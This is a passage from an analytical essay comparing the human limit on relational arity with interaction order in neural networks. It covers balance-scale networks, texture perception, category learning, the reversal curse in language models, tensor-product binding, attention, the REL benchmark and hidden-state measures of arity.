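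Even this inference is about the number of columns, and the reduction test can give a smaller number. Suppose a bank lends to people who have no unpaid debts and have either a job or a guarantor. The three conditions have a three-way interaction of −1, and rescaling can't remove it because the result is always yes or no. The relation has four arguments, counting the result, but tables with three columns are enough to rebuild it. When all the inputs and the result are yes-or-no, such a relation is irreducible only if, in some case, changing any single input would change the result. No applicant is in that position. For instance, someone with no debts and a job but no guarantor would be refused if they had debts or lost the job, but finding a guarantor would make no difference.

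A comparison between networks and people would therefore need the same preparation as the bar-graph experiment. The researcher would have to mask units that people treat as separate, choose one output and one scale, and ask people about the interactions of those same units. With the inputs, output and scale as given in each row, the examples have these values:

| Function or relation | Interaction order | Effective arity |
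|---|---|---|
| z = x + y | 1 | 3 |
| z = sum of n inputs | 1 | n + 1 |
| z = x + 2y | 1 | 2 |
| Dinner bills of 10, 12, 30 and 60 dollars | 2 | 2 |
| All k parts work, listing only the cars that pass | k | 1 |
| All k parts work, listing every car with its result | k | k + 1 |
| "Does z equal x + y?", listing only correct sums | 3 | 3 |
| Split vote among three people, listing only split votes | 2 | 3 |
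| Parity of n inputs, with the result | n | n + 1 |
| Product of three inputs that are 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the same product | 1 | 4 |
| Bank loan, with the result | 3 | 3 |

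## Which processes the limit of four covers

Even when the variables, output and scale match, a comparison between a network and a person can fail because the two are using different kinds of processes. Halford and colleagues apply their limit only to higher cognition, including reasoning, memory operations and understanding language. They exempt vision and other modules, meaning mental systems that each handle one kind of input. They say modules have a higher capacity, put no measurable load on a person and don't explain differences in intelligence. Thinking also doesn't change how modules work, whereas someone adding 3 and 2 can switch to multiplying them without any retraining.

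*Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* also exempts associative processes, in which a person or animal learns what to choose without representing how the options are related. In one kind of experiment, animals learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When first given a choice between B and D, even pigeons tend to choose B. A stronger learned preference for B than for D would produce this choice without transitive inference. The tendency weakens when B, C and D appear together, which would be odd if the animals knew the whole order.

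A better test is a task that requires the order itself. Andrews and Halford showed young children pairs of coloured blocks, with A above B, B above C and so on. The children had to work out the order of B and D and then add C. When they had B and D right, four-year-olds placed C correctly 42% of the time and six-year-olds 95% of the time.

These exemptions could be used to explain away any result that seems to break the limit. For example, five-month-old infants notice when one object added to another seems to make three, although Halford and colleagues say that children can't usually process ternary relations such as addition until about age five. They attribute the infants' success to an innate counting mechanism that humans share with other species. They may be right, but the theory needs a way to identify exempt processes other than by whether they exceed the limit, and the main test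 it offers is omnidirectional access.

### The balance scale

Omnidirectional access, described earlier for proportions, is the ability to recover any missing component of a relation, including the relation's name, from the others. Given mother-of(woman, ?), a person can answer "child", and they can also answer mother-of(?, child) and ?(woman, child). There may be more than one answer, since a woman may have several children, and some directions can be harder than others.

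Halford and colleagues apply this test to a network that McClelland described in 1995. The network predicts what happens to a beam with a weight on each side of its pivot. The beam tips towards the side where weight times distance from the pivot is larger, so a weight of 3 at distance 4 balances a weight of 2 at distance 6. Children below about eleven find such problems difficult, and even adults rarely multiply unless someone has taught them to. Halford and colleagues predicted that two- and three-year-olds could consider weight or distance but not both, and later experiments confirmed this.

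McClelland's network, which has a single hidden layer, learned to predict from two weights and two distances whether a beam would balance or which side would go down. It also reproduced several facts about children's performance that earlier theories had trouble explaining. Halford and colleagues agree that the network computes a function of four variables efficiently, but they do not accept that it represents the quaternary relation between them. If a beam balances with a weight of 3 at distance 4 on the left and an unknown weight at distance 6 on the right, a person who understands balance can work out that the unknown weight is 2. The network can't do this because it has no input for "balanced" and no output for a weight. Halford and colleagues would not say that a child who could only predict which way a beam would tip understood balance.

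One could still find the missing weight by trying different values until the network predicted balance. The network therefore contains the information in some form, but something outside it has to do the search. The test measures what a system can do with what it has learned, not whether its answers are correct.

*Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* uses a second, less convincing test, which takes success by a typical three-layer network as a good sign that a task is associative. But a three-layer network with enough hidden units can approximate almost any function, including addition and parity, so this test could classify nearly every task as associative.

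Arity and interaction order also differ here. "Balanced" is a quaternary relation between the weights and distances on the two sides, but the difference between the sides, W₁D₁ − W₂D₂, has an interaction order of two.

### Human sensitivity to high-order patterns

Like McClelland's network, an image classifier works in only one direction. It takes pixels and returns a label, and can't work backwards from the label to a missing patch. Comparing its interaction order with the limit of four therefore means comparing a perceptual process with deliberate reasoning. The fair comparison is with human perception or with categories people learn from examples. Without results from the masked-image test described earlier, the closest evidence on perception comes from artificial textures.

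These textures are grids of black and white pixels. In a second-order texture, certain pairs of pixels match more often than they would by chance. In the strongest fourth-order texture, called "even", every two-by-two block has an even number of black pixels. This is the parity function again, a quaternary relation in which any three pixels in a block are random but together determine the fourth.

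*Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) measured how strong such patterns have to be before people notice them. Participants saw a patch of texture against random noise, or a patch of noise against texture, for 120 milliseconds before more noise covered it. They then had to say whether the patch was at the top, bottom, left or right. Only four people took part, but each made 47,520 judgements.

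All four were most sensitive to pairs of pixels that share an edge, followed by diagonal pairs, the four-pixel pattern and finally patterns of three pixels. People therefore prefer low-order structure in that pairs are easiest to see, but they saw fourth-order patterns more easily than third-order ones. They saw the patterns too briefly to reason about individual blocks.

Hermundstad and colleagues explain the ranking by what varies in the natural world. They measured the same patterns in patches from 724 photographs and found that people were best at seeing the patterns that varied most from patch to patch. The agreement was between 0.987 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues (*Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures*, 2020) extended the approach to 66 measures of patterns in shades of grey and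 again predicted that pairs would stand out most.

The order of a pattern does not by itself determine whether people can see it, because the arrangement of the pixels matters too. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* describes experiments by Victor and Conte on fourth-order patterns that differed in the relative positions of their four pixels. The patterns that people saw best were also the most informative in photographs of the African savannah. Hermundstad and colleagues add that people are very insensitive to some multi-pixel patterns, which in natural images are predictable from simpler ones.

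People probably don't recognise the even texture by checking whether the number of black pixels is even. *The features that control discrimination of an isodipole texture pair* (2019) found that blocks of a single colour most influenced how people responded to it. These blocks are a good clue because a three-by-three block is all one colour in 1 of 16 cases in an even texture, compared with 1 of 256 in random noise. Patterns in blocks of eight or nine pixels could explain people's responses, but patterns in blocks of four or six could not. A detector for an all-black block of nine pixels has an interaction order of nine, although a person just sees a dark patch. Human vision may therefore go well beyond order four when order is measured in pixels.

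Photographs contain further structure that people can use. In *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, observers tried to tell natural images from ones generated by statistical models. They did worse when the model captured more of the regularities in natural images, but stayed well above chance even with the best model.

Other results support treating vision separately. Seamons, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *A lower bound on the number of mechanisms*, tested 27 textures with fourth- and higher-order structure and found only limited evidence that people improved by learning, as one would expect if thought can't change how the system works. Purpura, Victor and Katz (1994), in *Striate cortex extracts higher-order spatial correlations from visual textures*, traced some of this sensitivity to the primary visual cortex. *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics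 is predicted by efficient coding* extends the link with natural scenes to rats, which probably don't reason about quaternary relations.

### Learning categories from examples

Image classifiers learn from labelled examples, so experiments in which people learn this way are another fair comparison. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects varied in three features, each with two values, such as black or white, square or circle, and large or small. There are 70 ways to divide the objects, but *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that only six are structurally distinct.

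The table gives an example of each type and shows how the Fourier decomposition divides the variance in category membership among single features, pairs and all three features. The last column is the effective arity, counting the category as an argument.

| Type | Objects in the first category | Single features | Pairs | All three | Effective arity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
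| II | Black squares and white circles | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| III | Large squares and small black objects | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of black, square and large | 75% | 0% | 25% | 3 |
| V | Black objects, but with the large white square in place of the large black one | 25% | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| VI | Objects with an odd number of black, square and large | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

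People usually find Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V, which are about equally hard, and then Type VI. Nosofsky and colleagues tested 40 people on each type in a laboratory study, and the error rate fell below 10% within 15 blocks of training for every type except VI.

*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports an online replication with messier results. Thirty-eight people worked on each problem for up to 240 trials, enough to see each object about 30 times. They learned Type I quickly, but on almost every problem they took nearly twice as long as the laboratory participants, and many never mastered the problem they were given. Type II was only slightly easier than Types III to V.

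Type VI, which is parity, has only a three-way interaction and is the hardest, so people prefer low-order structure here. But interaction order doesn't explain the whole ranking. People in the laboratory learned Type II faster than Type IV, even though all the variance in Type II comes from pairs of features and three-quarters of the variance in Type IV comes from single features. Effective arity doesn't explain the ranking either, since Types V and VI both have an arity of four but differ in difficulty.

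*Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* reports that the initial difficulty of a problem closely follows the number of features a person has to consider, which is one for Type I, two for Type II and usually three for the rest. This explains why Type II is easier than Type IV, but not why Type VI is so much harder than the others. Jacob Feldman instead measures a concept's difficulty by the length of the shortest logical formula for the category. Features appear once in that formula for Type I, four times for Type II and ten times for Type VI.

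Type VI doesn't strictly require people to memorise all eight objects, although *Coordinating multiple mental faculties during learning* says it does. Anyone who notices the rule can count features instead. The rule has an arity of four, which is within the limit that Halford and colleagues give for adults, so the difficulty is in finding the rule, not in understanding it. Someone who memorises the eight objects has learned a function of order three without grasping how the features are related. So in people too, a high interaction order need not involve any high-arity relation.

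### Language models and the reversal curse

Language models are harder to exempt from the limit than image classifiers. Someone can tell a language model that a beam balances, give it any three of the four values and ask for the fourth. McClelland's network could not answer such questions. A language model seems to have omnidirectional access. If such access separates relational processes from associative ones, human reasoning would be the right comparison for language models.

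The main evidence against this is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models which had learned "A is B" often failed at "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used made-up celebrities so that the facts would be new to the models. In some facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in others the description always came first. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the problem more generally as difficulty with the inverse of a relation that the model otherwise handles well.

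*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different when reversed, and "night and day" suggests a contrast while "day and night" suggests something relentless. Training on such language gives a model little basis for treating "A is B" as symmetric. This is a good objection to careless tests, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) likewise warns that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. But it doesn't explain the celebrity results, because each description there fits only one person, and anyone who knows that Daphne Barrington directed the film should be able to say who directed it.

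The failure depends on how a model learns. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, so a sentence that begins with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from her name but not her name from the film. BERT instead learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, and *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found it immune to the reversal curse.

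In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several training methods. In their simplest test, models learned 19,800 made-up facts in both directions and another 200 in only one, and then had to reverse those 200. The two-way facts gave the models plenty of evidence that the relations were reversible. Two further tests used comparisons between nonsense words and the fictional celebrities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the reversed questions.

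| Training | Simple facts | Nonsense words | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Predict the next token after seeing a masked copy of the sentence | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Fill in masked words | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Either masking method, but never masking the item that the reversed question asks for | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the last two tests, the masked-word model was a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, while the others were versions of Gemma with four billion, so the differences between rows aren't due to training alone. All of these models are small by current standards. Still, the last row shows that masking helped only when it trained the model to recover the item that answers the reversed question.

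Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the internal states of the models that could reverse facts. If a model stored a fact once and could retrieve it in either direction, its states for the two directions should be more alike than its states for unrelated facts. They found little sign of this similarity. They also tested whether a linear classifier could recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In the next-token models trained with masked copies, the classifier couldn't distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. In the masked-word models, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same item. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as separate entries, although a nonlinear link between them remains possible.

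By Halford and colleagues' standard, such a model has learned two associations rather than one relation. Omnidirectional access can be more efficient in some directions than in others, but a score near zero in one direction means that access has failed. Separate storage would also require more practice for larger relations. A proportion, for example, has five components, counting its name, and a model might need practice in recovering each one.

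Research in 2026 treats the reversal curse as real but fixable. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines models that learn by filling in masked text. Judging by its title, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers a remedy for models that predict the next token.

The reversal curse affects facts that a model learned in training, but not facts in its prompt, which Coda-Forno and colleagues say language models can use flexibly. The same model can therefore be associative when it recalls a film director and relational when it solves a balance problem from numbers in the prompt. The exemption from the limit seems to fit recall. Human reasoning is a reasonable comparison for problems in the prompt, but that is no reason to expect the model to have a limit of four, which Halford and colleagues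 took from research on people.

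## Relational arity inside neural networks

A limit on arity might not be unique to people. It could come from the computational demands of representing relations, in which case any network that represents them in the same way would have a similar limit. Halford and colleagues argue for such demands using a network design in which arity and interaction order rise together. Language models work differently, and in them arity and interaction order again differ.

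### Relations as products of vectors

The design represents each person, object or relation by a vector, which lists the activity levels of a group of units. To store loves(John, Mary), the network multiplies together one element from each of the vectors for "loves", John and Mary, and repeats this for every possible combination of elements. The result is a tensor product, and each number in it is the activity of one "binding unit". A relation with two arguments takes three vectors, because one represents the relation's name.

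Suppose each vector has only two elements. "Loves" is (1, 0), John is (0.6, 0.8), Tom is (0.8, −0.6), Mary is (0.8, 0.6) and Wendy is (0.6, −0.8). There are eight binding units, but four of them stay at zero because the second element of "loves" is zero. The other four hold products of the elements for the two people. To add the fact that Tom loves Wendy, the network adds its products to the same units:

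| Elements multiplied | John loves Mary | Tom loves Wendy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of lover, first of loved | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| First of lover, second of loved | 0.36 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Second of lover, first of loved | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| Second of lover, second of loved | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

To find whom John loves, the network multiplies the totals by the matching elements of John's vector and adds the results. The first element of the answer is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.8, and the second is 0.6 × (−0.28) + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.6, which gives (0.8, 0.6), Mary's vector. Working backward from Wendy gives (0.8, −0.6), Tom's vector, so the network has omnidirectional access. It can also check a whole statement by multiplying the statement's own products by the matching totals and adding the results. "John loves Mary" gives 1 and "John loves Wendy" gives 0. These answers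 are exact because the vectors for the two lovers are at right angles, as are those for the two people they love. Overlapping vectors would cause some confusion between similar people.

Each binding unit multiplies one number from every vector, so it outputs zero if any of the vectors is set to zero. Under the masking formula, this product is a single interaction among all the vectors. Storing a relation with k arguments therefore requires an interaction of order k + 1, with one vector for each argument and one for the relation's name.

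The number of binding units is the length of the vectors raised to the power of the number of vectors. With ten elements in each vector, the numbers are:

| Arguments | Vectors | Binding units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 6 | 1,000,000 |

Extra facts about the same relation need no extra units. Halford and colleagues also stored addition and multiplication in the same units without interference, and switched between them by changing the vector for the relation's name. Retrieval takes only a few steps if all the units work at once, so the main computational demand is the number of units. That number depends on how many arguments the relation has rather than on the amount of information, and Halford and colleagues describe the human limit in the same way.

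Their simulations also suggest why the limit might be soft. They took a network for quaternary relations with 16 elements in each vector and deleted 15 of every 16 binding units, leaving as many as an intact ternary network has. It still reliably distinguished the facts it had stored from other statements. An overloaded network can thus handle an extra argument for a while, with more errors as the load grows. This makes the number four harder to derive, because the model gives a reason for a limit, but where the limit falls depends on vector length and the number of available units.

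In this design, the network can chunk two arguments by joining their vectors end to end and treating the result as one argument. For a ternary relation with ten-element vectors, this reduces the number of binding units from 10,000 to 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000. The units no longer multiply elements of one joined argument by elements of the other, so the interaction order drops from four to three and the network loses access to the relation between those two arguments.

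### Cheaper ways of binding

Other designs can represent relations of any arity with low-order interactions. In a model that Paul Smolensky published in 1990, the network multiplies each item's vector by its role's vector and adds the products, so loves(John, Mary) becomes lover × John + loved × Mary. Each product involves two vectors, however many arguments the relation has. But if the network also stores loves(Tom, Wendy) by adding lover × Tom and loved × Wendy, the sum contains two lovers and two loved people but nothing to indicate who loves whom.

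Giving each fact its own label solves this, and adds one more vector to each product. The interaction order is then three for a relation of any arity. This is the same method as naming John's tennis game "event 1", and Halford and colleagues find it just as implausible here. They add that a label doesn't indicate what its fact is about, so finding the right label might require searching through all of them.

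But their own formulas show that labelled facts can take far fewer units. With ten-element vectors, a quaternary relation takes about 41 units per fact, plus 90 shared by all the facts. A hundred facts take about 4,200 units, and the total doesn't reach 100,000 until there are about 2,400 facts. The steep growth in units is therefore a problem for someone who has to represent a large relation as a whole, for example to work out how doubling the distance changes velocity, whatever the distance is. It is a weaker explanation for why people find a puzzle with only six facts difficult.

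A third kind of model uses timing to link each role to whoever or whatever fills it. Units for "lover" and John fire together, and a moment later units for "loved" and Mary fire together. The model is limited by the number of distinct moments, or phases, that fit into one cycle without blurring together. Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimated this number at about five, though they thought up to ten might be possible with some interference. Hummel and Holyoak estimated four to six. Five phases would be enough for a relation's name and four arguments. Adding "John kisses Mary" to "John loves Mary" takes no more phases, because the same two people fill the corresponding roles.

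The timing models agree with Halford and colleagues' own model, which they take as a sign that the limit comes from processing relations and not from one particular architecture. They discount Smolensky's original model because it lacks some of the properties they require of relational knowledge. But the limit arises differently in the timing models. Tesar and Smolensky proposed in 1994 that binding by timing is mathematically a product of roles and items, with moments in time as the roles. On that view, every binding is a product of two vectors, so a network could be limited to four arguments without containing any fourth-order interaction.

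### What attention compares

The language models discussed so far are transformers, which hold a vector for each token and update it in a series of layers. Each layer has a part called attention, which computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, so every score compares two positions. It then converts a token's scores into weights that add up to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and usually adds the result to the token's existing vector.

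This does not restrict a layer to pairwise interactions. Suppose a word attends equally to itself and to three other words, A, B and C, and only A has a value, which is 1. If B and C are removed from the calculation, A gets half of the weight and the output is 1/2. With one of them present the output is 1/3, and with both it is 1/4. Without A it is always 0. The three-way interaction is

1/4 − 1/3 − 1/3 − 0 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 1/12.

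A three-way interaction among words A, B and C can arise in an attention layer because the words share a fixed amount of attention, even if the layer never compares B with C. More words would produce higher-order interactions in the same way. A high interaction order in a transformer is therefore no evidence that the model represents a relation with many arguments.

The pairwise scores do matter for irreducible relations. A set of pairwise comparisons could check the first three facts about John, Mark and their games, but not whether x + y = z, which is irreducibly ternary. A transformer can check this equation in steps. One layer copies x to the position of y and then adds them, and the next compares the sum with z. The intermediate sum works like a chunk or a person's running total.

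Adding two numbers is easy for a model that can tell which two to add. Finding any three numbers in a long list that satisfy x + y = z is harder, since a list of 1,000 numbers has about 500,000 pairs but only 1,000 positions in which to store their sums. An attention layer could score triples of positions instead of pairs, but for 1,000 positions it would need a billion scores instead of a million. The number of scores grows exponentially with arity, as does the size of a tensor product. Models that write out their reasoning can also write down partial results and read them back later. The design of a transformer therefore doesn't imply a fixed limit like the number of phases in a cycle, so researchers have to test for one.

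### The REL benchmark

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies Halford and colleagues' idea to language models. Its measure, also called relational complexity, is the number of arguments a solver must bind at once. This is separate from "operand complexity", the difficulty of working out what each argument is. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 on problems from algebra, biology and chemistry.

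Each algebra problem is a grid of numbers that follows a hidden rule, with one number missing. The model chooses from eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Rule | Arguments, according to REL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers in a row are the same | 1 | Nearly perfect |
| Each number differs from the previous one by a fixed amount | 2 | Nearly perfect |
| Every row has the same n numbers in a different order | n | Two models at chance with 30 columns |
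| The last number comes from adding or subtracting all the others in its row | n | At most 21% with 9 columns |
| Sum of four earlier numbers in a three-dimensional grid | 4 | 56–64% on small grids, 77–87% on large ones |
| Sum of five earlier numbers in a three-dimensional grid | 5 | 41–50% on small grids, 53–64% on large ones |
| Sum of neighbouring numbers, modulo 7 | 6 | About 12% |

The results show that input size isn't the main problem. On 30-by-30 grids, the models still reached 91% with the simplest rules, while two of them did no better than guessing when the rows were reordered.

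In the main biology task, the model receives genetic sequences from many taxa (species or larger groups) and their evolutionary tree, and has to name the distantly related taxa that share a stretch of sequence. REL counts each of these taxa as an argument. The three models' average accuracy fell from 35% with four such taxa to 1% with 25. The number of these taxa accounted for 24% to 44% of the explainable variance in each model's performance, compared with 6% to 17% for the next most important factor.

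More computation made little difference. Raising the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens added about two or three percentage points on two of the algebra tasks and changed the chemistry results by an average of 0.4%. On the evolution task, taking the best of five attempts raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47% to 60% with four taxa, but from 0% to only 7% with 25. The researchers conclude that the models have an intrinsic difficulty binding many things at once.

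The paper gives no scores for people, so it can't show whether the models start to have difficulty at a higher or lower arity than people do. Its three main models date from late 2025. The one newer model, GPT-5.4, was tested on a chemistry task that involves completing a set of molecules. Even with specialist software, it found only about 9% of the missing molecules, fewer than GPT-5.2 found without the software.

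### Problems with the counts

The case for arity is weaker than the benchmark's results suggest, for several reasons the researchers don't raise. One is that REL treats step-by-step solutions inconsistently. In one chemistry task, the model decides whether up to 50 molecules all have the same formula. REL counts this as binary because a solver can compare each molecule in turn with the shared formula. A solver can also compute a row sum by adding one number at a time, yet REL counts that as having n arguments. The evolution task could be binary by the same reasoning, since a solver who has found the shared stretch of sequence can check the taxa for it one by one.

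A row follows the rule about reordered numbers if it contains only the right numbers and repeats none of them. Tables of pairs are enough to define this relation, so its effective arity is two, even with 30 columns. The models' failure on large grids therefore can't be a failure to grasp an irreducible relation with 30 arguments.

Some of the transcripts suggest another cause. The researchers report that Claude often discussed several possible rules and kept going back over them until it ran out of tokens. When it did settle on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude could then almost always find the missing number. The hard part seems to have been discovering the rule, as it was for people learning to sort objects by parity. This would also explain why the models did better on sums of four and five numbers when the grids were larger, since larger grids give more examples of the rule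 without changing its arity.

Scores don't closely follow REL's argument counts either. In a further test with five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 found the missing number in 91% of reordered grids with nine columns, which have nine arguments by REL's count. It found the number in 25% of row-sum grids with only three columns, although applying the rule takes a single addition or subtraction.

The modular sum is the most interesting case for comparing arity with interaction order. An ordinary sum has an interaction order of one, but a sum modulo 7 behaves like parity, so if the numbers vary freely, its whole effect is an interaction among all of them. Going from the sum of five numbers to the modular sum of six therefore adds an argument and raises the interaction order from one to six. Either change could have reduced the models to guessing, and so could the extra difficulty of discovering that the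 rule involves the number 7.

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* is inconsistent about how many numbers the rule adds. The main text gives six, but the appendix describes grids built from four neighbours, two in the same row and two in the same column. If the appendix is right, the models scored 56% to 87% on ordinary sums of four numbers and about 12% on modular sums of four. Both sums would have four terms, so arity would not explain the difference, but interaction order might.

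The appendix's method also allows a shortcut. Here is a grid that follows its rule:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Centre | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom-right number is 1 because the other numbers in its row and column add up to 4 + 0 + 5 + 6 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. But 0 + 6 − 5 also gives 1, using only three numbers. The same shortcut, modulo 7, works for every position in any three-by-three grid of this kind. Relational complexity is supposed to depend on the least demanding strategy, so the right count for these grids would be lower than six.

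In the evolution task, much of the decline may come from the scoring, because an answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right taxa. If a model has the same independent chance of getting each taxon right, a score of 35% with four taxa implies a chance of about 77% per taxon. With 25 taxa, the chance of getting them all right would then be 0.77^25, or about 0.1%. The actual score of 1% is slightly better than this, so the fall from 35% doesn't show that each taxon became harder to identify.

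The same calculation fits an experiment in which the researchers told a model to work through the evolution task in fixed steps. The expected scores below come from the score with four taxa:

| Taxa | Ordinary prompt | Expected | Step-by-step prompt | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | | 65% | |
| 10 | 15% | 14% | 25% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 7% |

Because the benefit of the step-by-step prompt shrinks, the researchers infer that the bottleneck is holding many bindings in parallel. Independent mistakes would produce much the same pattern, and would also fit Gemini's typical error, which was to name some of the right taxa and omit others. But they don't fit all the errors, since GPT-5.2 tended to pick taxa with high numbers, and Claude often identified relevant taxa and then rejected them.

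The chemistry results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The average score was 66% for judging whether molecules share a formula, 38% for finding the largest structure they have in common, and 26% for completing a set of molecules. REL counts the first two tasks as binary, so the largest drop occurs where arity stays the same. The three scores also measure different things. The first task has yes-or-no answers, so guessing does fairly well, while the last score is the proportion of missing molecules the model found, out of an average of 29.

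### A test of interpreting interactions

Another biology task resembles the 2005 bar-graph experiment. Biologists have measured how well certain proteins work with every combination of a few mutations. REL shows the model a table of these measurements and asks it to choose the best description of how the mutations affect one another. REL determines the correct answer with the AND-type formula, using the unmutated protein as the baseline.

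One example in REL considers two mutations to a protein. The protein scores 2.40 with neither, 1.75 with the first, 1.25 with the second and 0.57 with both. The interaction is 0.57 − 1.25 − 1.75 + 2.40, or about −0.03. REL ignores interactions smaller than 12% of the range of scores, which is 0.22 here, so the right answer is that the mutations act independently.

GPT-5.2 took this test on data from five proteins, three of which had tables for more than three mutations:

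| Mutations | Rows in the table | Accuracy across proteins | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 77–83% | 33% |
| 3 | 8 | 16–35% | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 40–47% | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 13–16% | 25% |
| 6 | 64 | 7–12% | 25% |

Accuracy falls sharply from two to three mutations but rises again with four, which suggests that the fall doesn't mark a limit. With five and six mutations, accuracy is well below chance, so the model must have preferred certain wrong answers or given some answers that the researchers couldn't use.

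Larger tables also do not require the model to interpret interactions of a correspondingly high order. With five or six mutations, the answers describe the strongest pair, the strongest group of three that contains it, and whether the remaining mutations matter. In the bar-graph experiment, people had to interpret the highest-order interaction itself. Giving people and models the same tables and asking both about that interaction would measure them on a single scale. The experimenter could calculate the interaction order from the table, which would also avoid the problem of deciding how many arguments a task has.

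### A trace of arity in hidden states

All of these tests examine a model's answers. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) instead looks for signs of arity in a model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token after each layer. Kobrosly wrote prompts containing relations with three to six arguments and ran them through three Llama models, with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

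The measure is based on handedness. If two arrows start from the same point, the second is either clockwise or anticlockwise from the first, and swapping them reverses the direction. Three arrows in space can also be left-handed or right-handed. For any number of arrows, the handedness is given by the sign, plus or minus, of a number called the determinant. For each group of tokens that fill the roles of one relation, Kobrosly compresses the hidden states to as many dimensions as there are tokens in the group, then calculates the sign.

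The next step is to measure how consistent the signs are, using entropy. The entropy is 0 if all the groups have the same sign and 1 if half are positive and half negative. For comparison, Kobrosly scrambles the groups so that the tokens no longer belong to the same relation. The table gives the entropy of the scrambled groups minus that of the real ones:

| Arguments | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
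|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

If the scrambled groups were evenly split between positive and negative signs, a difference of 0.64 would mean that about 93% of the real groups had the same sign, and a difference of 0.11 would mean that about 70% did. Kobrosly also repeated the calculation at other sizes, and in all twelve cases the difference was largest when the size matched the relation's arity. When the group included the relation's name as well as its arguments, the size with the largest difference usually went up by one, just as the name requires an extra vector in a tensor product.

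This is a preprint by a single researcher, and the prompts are synthetic. The table shows the layers where the effect was strongest, which exaggerates it, but the effect stayed positive when Kobrosly chose the layers using half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. When the prompts' wording varied, results were consistent in the largest model and mixed in the two smaller ones.

The measure detects a trace of how many arguments a relation has, but it does not measure capacity. The smallest model has a larger value than the largest model in every row of the table. The values also do not drop after four arguments, and in all three models the values for five and six are higher than the value for three. The measure does not establish that the models contain high-order interactions either, because it is Kobrosly, not the model, who multiplies numbers from all six tokens together when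 calculating a six-token determinant.

A second experiment tested whether the arrangement of hidden states affects a model's answers. The prompts contained an eight-by-eight grid in which "YES" or "NO" marked whether each row was linked to each column. Kobrosly took the hidden states for these markers from one grid and used them to alter the model's processing of another. Transferring only the states' positions relative to one another made the two larger models answer almost exactly as they had for the first grid, while transferring only their average had almost no effect. The smallest model was right 25% of the time on unaltered grids, so this finding doesn't extend to it. A link between a row and a column is a binary relation, so the experiment doesn't test whether models use the arrangements found for relations with three to six arguments.

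## Does high interaction order put a network beyond human comprehension?

The case for networks being beyond human understanding can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks rely on interactions among more than four inputs.
2. To understand such an interaction, a person has to process all of its variables at once.
3. People cannot process more than about four variables at once.
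4. So people cannot understand what the network has learned.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody appears to have published it in full, though researchers do hold parts of it. According to *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), users can easily interpret additive models because these contain no interactions between features. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) allow interactions between two inputs only, because a pairwise interaction fits on a heat map, a chart with one input along each side and colours for the size of the effect. That limit comes from flat charts and would hold even for people who could think about ten variables at once. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues come close to the argument's conclusion when they describe neural networks and other highly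 accurate models as usually not intelligible.

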